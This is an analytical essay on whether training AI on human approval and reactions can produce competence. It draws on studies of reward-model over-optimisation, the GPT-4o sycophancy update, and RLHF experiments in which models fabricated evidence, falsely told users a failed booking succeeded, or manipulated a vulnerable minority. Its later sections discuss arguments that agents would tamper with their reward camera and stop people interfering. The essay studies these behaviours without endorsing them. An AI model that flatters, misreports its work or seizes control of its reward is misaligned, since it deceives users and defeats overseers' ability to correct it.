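For many tasks, a judge can reward performance that exceeds their own ability, so the objection is false in the stronger form it often takes. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes most people a while, but anyone can check on paper that 89 × 97 is right. Most of the people who trained Deep TAMER to bowl ended up losing to it, but they could see how many pins had fallen. Few people who can recognise a good backflip can do one.

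Khurram Javed, who founded a company with Sutton, gives an example that supports this, although he uses it to make a different point. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he imagines a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. Human expertise would limit any attempt to train it on artificial data, because experts would have to work out what data to generate. He concludes that the drone should learn from its own experience. But someone who knows nothing about echolocation can still see whether the drone has hit a wall. Lack of expertise limits what people can teach by instruction much more than what they can reward after watching the result.

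A recent mathematical discovery shows how much depends on whether people judge an approach before or after it produces a result. In 1946 Paul Erdős made a conjecture about how many pairs of dots in a flat pattern can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model found a counterexample in May 2026. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, experts had largely agreed with Erdős and had put more effort into proving the conjecture than disproving it. If asked to rate possible approaches, they might well have given the search for a counterexample a low score. Yet several mathematicians verified the proof when OpenAI showed it to them, and one of them, Will Sawin, soon improved on the result.

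The same experts might therefore have held a learner back by judging its plans, but not by judging its finished proofs. However, a learner judged only on finished work gets no credit for partial progress along the way.

Consulting more people corrects only some errors. Suppose 101 people judge which of two plans is better, and each has an independent 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If a common misconception lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. Pooling reactions from many households therefore removes individual mistakes but strengthens shared ones. The ceiling is lowest where nearly everyone is wrong in the same way, as with the frozen pipe.

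### How well experts judge plans

Research proposals are a hard test of prejudgement because people have to choose between them before anyone knows the results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well people and AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals written by a model. Four people scored each proposal separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

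Before the discussions, two researchers comparing two proposals for the same question preferred the same one only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49% overall afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept confident preferences in which the two scores differed by at least two points out of five, leaving 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal in 60% of these pairs, and nearly all the other models were close to chance.

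Low agreement does not prove that the researchers were guessing. If one proposal in each pair really is better, and two judges are each right with probability q, independently of each other, they agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

An agreement of 53% then corresponds to a q of about 62%. But if the judges share misconceptions, they can agree often and still be wrong. TASTE can't be used to tell whether this happens, because its correct answers are the researchers' own preferences and nobody carried out the proposals.

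The researchers also worked quickly. One reader, commenting on *TASTE*, puts the time at about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and argues that neither people nor models had enough time to form a considered opinion. More time would probably help. But an owner who winces at a plan reacts in about a second, so the experts' ten-minute judgements, if anything, overstate how good everyday prejudgements are.

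In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) compared predictions with results, using models as both researchers and judges. Six models proposed 415 small experiments based on seven papers about language processing, and ranked them. A separate program then attempted every experiment. The models' first choices were better than random choices at identifying the experiment that other models later valued most, but Kanke found no clear evidence that they were better than picking whichever experiment the model had written down first. *SoundnessBench* (2026) reports that models are persistently too optimistic when they judge whether a proposed machine-learning study is sound. Replacing the human evaluator with a model would therefore not yet remove the ceiling on judging proposed research.

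### Helping the judge

Yang and colleagues point out that when tasks approach or exceed expert difficulty, evaluators may need a model's help to find mistakes. This is part of a wider problem called scalable oversight, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines as rewarding the intended behaviour correctly even when people can't judge it efficiently.

One proposed solution is recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and others at DeepMind described in 2018. The idea is to train assistants on tasks that people can judge, then use those assistants to help people judge harder tasks. With a tax return, it could work like this:

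1. People train one helper to compare the figures in a return with the receipts, and another to find the tax rule for each expense. Both jobs are easy to check.
2. The owner reads the helpers' reports and judges the whole return. Her judgements train the assistant that prepares returns.
3. Once that assistant is reliable, it helps her judge something larger, such as a plan for her retirement.

This could also make everyday reactions more useful. If a helper points out that the return claims the same train fare twice, she frowns today instead of in eight months, and the assistant can easily connect the frown with the mistake.

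But errors accumulate. If judging a return requires 20 reports and each is right 98% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. A retirement plan that relies on several such returns has a much weaker basis. The method also requires a task that can be divided into parts people can judge. Baig and colleagues found that some disagreements arose because a researcher had misread a proposal, and a helper could correct the misreading. Others were about whether a technique would work, which a helper can't settle without knowing the answer.

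### Leaving the judgement to a program

Developers can also stop relying on a person's verdict. In their August 2026 survey, Yang and colleagues arrange the alternatives on a ladder:

- L0: people supply an answer or a judgement for each training example.
- L1: a reward model or another reusable evaluator applies people's criteria to many examples.
- L2: the reward comes from another source, such as the model's own confidence, agreement among its answers, a stored reference answer or what happens in the environment.
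- L3: the system also generates or selects its own tasks and environments.
- L4: rewards, tasks and the learner develop together, while people set the aims and safety limits and check the results independently.

An owner's reactions belong at L0 of the ladder, and a reward model trained on them belongs at L1. The ladder sorts methods by how much people still have to contribute, not by whether the feedback is grounded. Relief from a headache, for example, measures the result directly but is also at L0. A learner at L0 can therefore avoid the ceiling set by prejudgement.

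Human judgement has faults, but it comes from outside the model. Rewarding a model based on its own outputs has other risks. A model rewarded for confidence can become surer of its mistakes. Yang and colleagues also describe training that rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Performance can improve at first, then collapse as the model learns to exploit the vote.

A proof checker does too, and it can judge work that nobody could read in a reasonable time. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that there was no paper, only code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann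 Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) puts the code at 17.4 million lines, which would take about 20 months to read at one line a second for eight hours a day. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's library of mathematics, endorsed the proof the day after the announcement, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026).

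Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a simpler relative of the P ≠ NP problem, again with versions for Lean. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the result concerns the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

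In such cases, people still have to judge whether the theorem written in the proof checker's formal language means the same as the theorem in ordinary words. The checker can't confirm this, as Yang and colleagues note, but comparing the two is much less work than reading the proof. Human judgement may also have shaped the search, since Alpöge guided Claude from a simpler mathematical setting towards the one that worked.

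These proofs show that AI systems can produce work whose correctness no person could judge by reacting to it. They don't show how developers trained the systems, so we can't tell from them how much human reward contributed or whether it would have been enough. They also make checkable rewards look more attractive where they exist.

### A theorem about an ideal learner

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) presents a mathematical result about an idealised agent that learns from rewards a person may provide. The agent can call on a human mentor, who shows it what to do, and a separate person, the operator, can give it rewards between 0 and 1. Cohen and colleagues want a human operator for tasks that nobody knows how to reward automatically, such as constructing good arguments.

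The agent considers a huge set of possible descriptions of the world and updates their probabilities as it observes what happens. Its life is divided into episodes. In most of them, it takes the most probable description and chooses the actions that should earn the most reward before the episode ends. In others, the mentor chooses the actions. The probability of handing an episode to the mentor is

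min(1, η × expected information gain)

where η is a positive constant and the information gain is how much the agent expects to learn by watching. The proof then has three main steps:

1. The agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so there is only a finite amount to learn. The probability of asking the mentor therefore falls to zero.
2. Its predictions become accurate, both for what would happen if the mentor acted and for what will happen if it follows its own plan.
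3. It chooses the plan with the highest predicted reward, which can't be lower than the reward it predicts for the mentor. Since both predictions are now accurate, its real reward can't stay noticeably lower either.

If V stands for the expected reward in episode i, the result is that, with probability 1,

lim inf (V_agent − V_mentor) ≥ 0 as i → ∞

For any margin, however small, the agent's expected reward falls short of the mentor's by more than that margin in only finitely many episodes.

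The main assumption is that the agent assigns a probability above zero to both the true description of the world and the mentor's true way of acting. One way to ensure this is to have the agent consider every computable function. It would then have to simulate the whole world and many alternative worlds, and Cohen and colleagues say that no computer could come close to running such an agent. The theorem also places no limit on how long the agent may take to catch up with the mentor.

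Cohen and colleagues call the result human-level intelligence because it holds whatever tasks earn the reward. That is reasonable if the operator rewards good work, but the theorem only compares the agent's reward with its mentor's, however well or badly the operator judges. If the operator prefers thermostats to warm water, the agent will eventually earn at least as much reward as a mentor would, perhaps by recommending thermostats. So the mentor's ability need not limit the agent's reward, but the theorem doesn't remove the ceiling set by the operator's judgement.

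They also suspect, but label as speculation, that the agent's performance would be "vastly superhuman". People draw only a fraction of the possible inferences from what they observe, whereas this agent would draw them all. Given enough data about cancer, it might propose groundbreaking research even if its mentor were bad at the subject, though the operator would still have to recognise that the research was good. The agent also learns from the mentor's demonstrations, not from human reward alone, so the theorem supports the strong claim less than it first appears to.

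### Matching people and surpassing them

General intelligence, as defined here, only requires a machine to match people, while Silver and Sutton's ceiling mainly concerns surpassing them. They accept that machines can learn many human abilities to a competent level by imitating people, and they want grounded rewards for discoveries that people haven't made.

They suggest, for example, that a machine trained on the human thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, while one trained 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. Neither could have corrected the beliefs of its time without testing them against the world. But a machine that reasoned as well as the people around it, about as many things, would have been generally intelligent by the standard of its day, even if it believed in spirits.

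To train a machine to human-level generality, evaluators need to tell competent work from poor work. People can usually do that for tasks they perform themselves, so a ceiling set by their ability would still allow a machine to reach that level.

Among millions of households, somebody will know about almost any task, but averaging everyone's reactions would lose much of that knowledge. Suppose one user in 200 is a heating engineer who always approves of warm water and never of the thermostat, while everyone else reacts like the owner. Average approval would still be about 30% for the water and 80% for the thermostat. A reward model given information about who was judging could give the engineers' reactions more weight. Grounded feedback would work without identifying any engineers, because the households that tried the warm water would usually get their heating back.

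Going beyond human level is harder where people can't recognise better work, no automatic test exists and the consequences take years to appear. Choosing a research direction and planning a city's transport are often like this. Human reactions to such plans could train a machine to propose what informed people already find convincing. To find out whether an unpopular plan is better, somebody would have to carry it out and measure the result.

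## Whether seeking approval produces competence

Suppose the household assistant has one hour left before a tax deadline. It can check the figures against the receipts, which cuts the chance of an error from 20% to 5%. Or it can write a warm, confident summary, which makes the owner 5 percentage points more likely to be pleased, whether or not the figures are right. She notices one error in ten on the day, so checking raises her chance of being pleased by 1.5 points (15 × 0.1), and training on her reactions favours the summary. Training would favour checking only if she noticed more than a third of the errors.

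People react to how good work looks, so a learner that gets better at winning approval may not get better at its tasks. When the job is putting the shopping away, looking done is nearly the same as being done, so approval trains the learner to do the job. But a tax return can look right and still contain errors, and a stronger learner may only get better at making it look right. The robots that stepped back and forth to collect praise also won approval without doing their task, but anybody could see that they never arrived, whereas an owner reading a persuasive summary of faulty work sees nothing wrong.

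### When the score rises and the quality falls

Over-optimisation of a reward model means pushing a learner so hard towards a high predicted reward that the prediction keeps rising while the true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human evaluators. They trained smaller reward models to predict which of two answers the gold model would score higher, then selected or trained for answers that the smaller models scored highly. As this optimisation increased, the gold model's scores first rose and then fell.

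In the simplest method, best-of-n, a language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks one. The average gold score then follows

gold score = d(α − βd), where d² = log n − (n − 1)/n

d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β is how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that rate. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, choosing among 16 answers gives a gold score of 0.99, and choosing among 1,400 gives 1.25. Choosing among 60,000 gives only 1.16, because the search now finds answers that the small reward model scores too highly. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall.

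Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy did not make the problem worse. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from the process than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at about the same distance, and the gap between its gold score and the reward model's score was almost the same.

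Random errors in the score need not make quality fall. Gao and colleagues show that if quality and error are independent and both follow bell curves, optimisation still improves quality, but by less than it raises the score. If the errors also vary as much as quality does, quality rises by half as much as the score. Quality can fall when errors favour a particular kind of bad answer, such as a long or confident one. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) adds that a reward model which overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks them correctly. Depending on the errors, quality can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

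Recent experiments with other kinds of reward have also found a gap between reward and competence. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model learned to answer medical questions from rewards based on a checklist of criteria. Its true score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while its checklist score kept rising to 72%. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model that learned to sound more like a lawyer, giving longer answers with more citations and legal jargon. Its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. It got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only four of its earlier mistakes.

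More judgements help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified setting the gain over the original policy can't exceed

σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread in quality among possible answers, K limits how far the policy may move, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of answers relevant to a given request. Suppose p is 0.01, K is no obstacle, and each of the 4.2 million judgements that a very talkative owner might give in a year counts as one comparison. The limit is then 4.8σ. A million such households would raise it only to 7.1σ. The formula also implies that K should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since going further risks over-optimisation.

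The proof assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others, whereas real reward models generalise between similar answers. But when Aouad and colleagues trained such models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain still followed the predicted curve closely, even after they added noise that reversed a third of the labels. This is encouraging for learning from unreliable decoders. They have not yet tested the result with human preferences, or by training a policy instead of selecting among finished answers.

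This experiment, like the one from 2022, used a larger model as the standard for true quality, so both measured how far a reward model differs from its judge. When the judge is human, what she approves of can also differ from what is good, and more data about her approval can't correct that.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI encountered the second gap with an update to GPT-4o, released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributed them to too much focus on short-term feedback.

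According to OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. OpenAI thought these ratings had probably amplified the shift towards flattery, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

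The checks before release mostly looked good. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and their patterns of use. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users. None of the tests used to decide on releases measured flattery. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for flattery in future, to let behaviour problems block a release even when users' reactions looked good, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

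Several things changed at once, so the episode doesn't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed. It is better evidence about using reactions as a test. Patterns of use, which are implicit judgements, failed to reveal the problem, just as explicit judgements did. A household that relied on its own reactions to check its assistant would be in the same position, because the assistant would have charmed the people checking it.

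### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled experiment that looked for the same effect. One model answered questions about long passages, such as stories, and argued for its answers, while another wrote programs. Both tasks had known solutions. The first model's reward came from models of human judgements, and the second's came from the two easiest tests for each problem, which resembled the quick checks people had made in a pilot study. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups were paid more for correct verdicts.

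| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong work that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, model of general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, model of judgements on this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. After training, the first model produced more convincing fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read, so the students had to rely on their own tests, which many faulty programs passed. One such program passed every test a student wrote but 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the original model's attempt. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, it improved and the models misled people far less often.

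A later replication undermines the results for passages. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training program had cut passages averaging about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. In 86% to 88% of cases, what remained didn't contain enough information for the learner to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage, so it had no way to recognise the right answer.

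Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general preferences, using a newer model, asking it to reason before answering, and giving both the learner and the reward model the full text. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the text again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though it didn't get worse. They did not repeat the human study or the programming experiment, so the finding about programs still stands, although the training program had also cut off about a third of the programming problems. They still accept that human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in products trained on users' feedback.

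The two studies are largely consistent. Approval can train competence when the learner can be right and the judge can tell. If either condition fails, the learner may learn only to persuade. An owner who can't see whether the assistant has cancelled her gas contract is in much the same position as a reward model that wasn't given the passage.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues built such situations on purpose in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). In one, a chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed out of the user's sight. Simulated users tended to react badly to news of an error. After training on their feedback, the chatbot claimed that the booking had succeeded or hinted that this was a bad time to travel. In another, users talked about their problems, and in one version only 2% of them rewarded the chatbot for encouraging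 harmful habits. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from hints about their character and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Language models played all the users, and Williams and colleagues call one of their settings unrealistic. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how many real people react this way. But they suggest that a small minority would be enough to teach a learner bad habits, and that anyone looking only at the learner's average behaviour could miss those habits.

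### Are involuntary reactions harder to exploit?

Involuntary reactions are harder to fake than ratings. A customer who politely thanks an assistant for a failed attempt would find it harder to hide her disappointment from a camera, and harder still from electrodes. But a sincere reaction can still be mistaken. If the assistant falsely says it has booked her flight, she feels real relief, and her brain shows no response to the error because she doesn't know about it.

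Such reactions also leave little time for thought, since a smile takes about a second. The readers judging passages had three minutes and a reason to be careful, and wrong answers still fooled them. Someone filling in a rating can notice that an answer is flattering her and mark it down, but she can't take back a smile. An assistant that learned from faces might discover that people react better to bad news after dinner, or that complimenting their garden makes up for a late bill. The drawing program that learned from viewers' expressions gave its cats bigger smiles. That was fine because charm is part of what people want from a drawing of a cat, but charm doesn't make a tax return more accurate.

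Her mood makes this worse if the assistant can influence it. A bad night's sleep only adds noise to the reward, but the assistant can learn to raise the reward by cheering her up before showing her the bill. The more it knows about her, the better it can do this.

On the other hand, everyday reactions include reactions to real results, such as swearing at the next gas bill. Involuntary reactions are therefore probably less useful than considered ratings just after the assistant has spoken, when charm has the most effect, but more useful later, when people see the results. A direct test would train one copy of a model on people's ratings and another on their decoded reactions to the same work, then compare the accuracy of the two copies.

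### Wanting the reaction itself

A chatbot can learn to flatter without planning to. Steven Byrnes argues that a capable learner that gets nearly all its behaviour from rewards will come to make plans to bring about whatever reliably happens just before its reward. If a person delivers the reward by pressing a button, the learner will try to get the button pressed, and will take control of the button if it can. For the household assistant, the event before the reward is a smile. It can produce smiles by repairing the boiler, or by convincing people that it has when it hasn't.

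Punishing lies doesn't solve this, because the owner can punish only the lies she catches, which also rewards better lying. Developers usually fix such problems by changing the reward when they see bad behaviour. Byrnes expects this to work until a learner can foresee the change and plan around it, for example by hiding the behaviour. He makes an exception for today's language models, which in his view get most of their behaviour from imitating human text. His argument therefore counts most against the strong claim, and would count more against the middle claim if developers relied more on rewards.

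Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne go further in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They imagine a box that displays a number for how well the world is going, and an agent that receives the number through a camera. The agent can explain its past rewards in two ways. Either the number on the box counts, or whatever number the camera sees counts. Both fit everything so far. The agent can find out which is right by holding a piece of paper with a high number on it in front of the camera. The reward goes up, and from then on the agent has reason to control what the camera sees and to stop people from interfering. The argument rests on six premises:

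1. The agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as people do.
2. It plans rationally when uncertain, and takes into account what an experiment could teach it.
3. It has no strong initial bias towards the explanation its designers intended.
4. An experiment to distinguish the explanations costs little.
5. If no theoretical argument rules something out, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it.
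6. An advanced agent will probably beat less capable opponents at any contest it is possible to win.

The third premise looks weakest for a pretrained model, which was trained on a great deal of text about what people mean by praise and might strongly favour the intended explanation. Human behaviour is another reason to doubt the premise, because people learn partly from rewards, yet many refuse addictive drugs that would be very rewarding. Byrnes's explanation is that a learner judges a plan by its current values, before the new reward has changed them. On his account, an assistant that valued smiles might have no motive to tamper with the camera, but it would still try to produce smiles by any means available.

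### Able but not useful

Both arguments assume a learner that can already understand its surroundings and make plans that people fail to stop. Even picking out the 2% of users who welcome bad advice requires some understanding of people. The arguments therefore can't show that human reward would fail to produce such a learner. If they are right, the machine might well be generally intelligent as defined here, but its owner might still be unable to trust it with a routine task such as paying a bill.

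Approval that is easy to win is a more direct threat to capability, because an assistant learns from a reward only while it can still gain more of it. Suppose charm alone wins the assistant 95% of the approval it could get. Everything it might learn about boilers, taxes and travel is then worth at most the remaining 5%, and noise in the decoder could easily hide that. If the assistant controlled the camera, it would get full reward whatever it did and would learn nothing more from the reward. This weakens the premise that almost any reward in a rich environment will produce general abilities.

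But lower scores don't necessarily mean that a learner has lost an ability, so the legal model may still be able to work out the right answers. Researchers could check by rewarding it for correct answers and measuring how quickly its scores recover. A fast recovery would suggest that the proxy had misdirected the model's abilities, while a slow one would suggest that the model had lost them.

### Correcting the signal

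One reply is to keep updating the reward model as the learner changes, so that its training data includes the learner's new tricks. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a small language model and simulated human labels. In each of four rounds, they collected judgements of the model's latest answers, trained a new reward model and then trained the policy again. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, especially when they kept the judgements from earlier rounds. For most versions, however, the gains tailed off after three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after four. Updating also only makes the reward model better at predicting the owner's judgements, so if she likes confident summaries of wrong tax returns, it will learn to reward them.

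Combining several signals can help if they don't share the same faults. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) combines several reward models so that a learner has more trouble exploiting the quirks of any one. Reward models that learned from the same owner would still share her blind spots. A stronger judge may not prevent this exploitation either. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reward models that reason before scoring did better on validation tests, but their advantage shrank and often reversed when developers trained a policy against them. When Williams and colleagues used a language model to filter out harmful conversations, the chatbot sometimes learned to manipulate more subtly.

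The GPT-4o update suggests that the balance between signals matters as much as their number, since the signal that discouraged flattery was still present but was outweighed by the others. A program's test suite would be a more independent check on the owner's opinion, but adding one means abandoning the middle claim and keeping only the weak one.

Judging work after its consequences are known has the best experimental support, and the reward still comes from human judgement. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained shopping assistants in two ways. One version learned from simulated customers' satisfaction straight after the conversation. The other learned from their satisfaction after they had also seen a simulated outcome, such as whether the television they bought had the resolution they needed. The assistant can change what a customer expects but not the simulated outcome, so false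 promises no longer earn it a higher reward.

In a test with 200 real people, the two versions were almost equally popular at first:

| Measure | Trained on immediate reactions | Trained on reactions after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
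| Share of buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

Customers' immediate satisfaction didn't reveal which adviser was good, but they could easily tell once they knew what they had bought. The version trained on hindsight also did better outside shopping. On a set of tests for made-up information, it averaged 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the version trained on immediate reactions.

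Liang and colleagues warn that outcomes which unfold in many stages over a long time would need more elaborate simulations. A tax return has this kind of outcome. But the assistant's owner might not need a full simulation if a helper program could show her the likely errors before she reacted. If she then noticed 80% of them instead of 10%, checking the receipts would make her 12 percentage points more likely to be pleased, while a warm summary would make her 5 points more likely. Her approval would therefore train the assistant to check the receipts.
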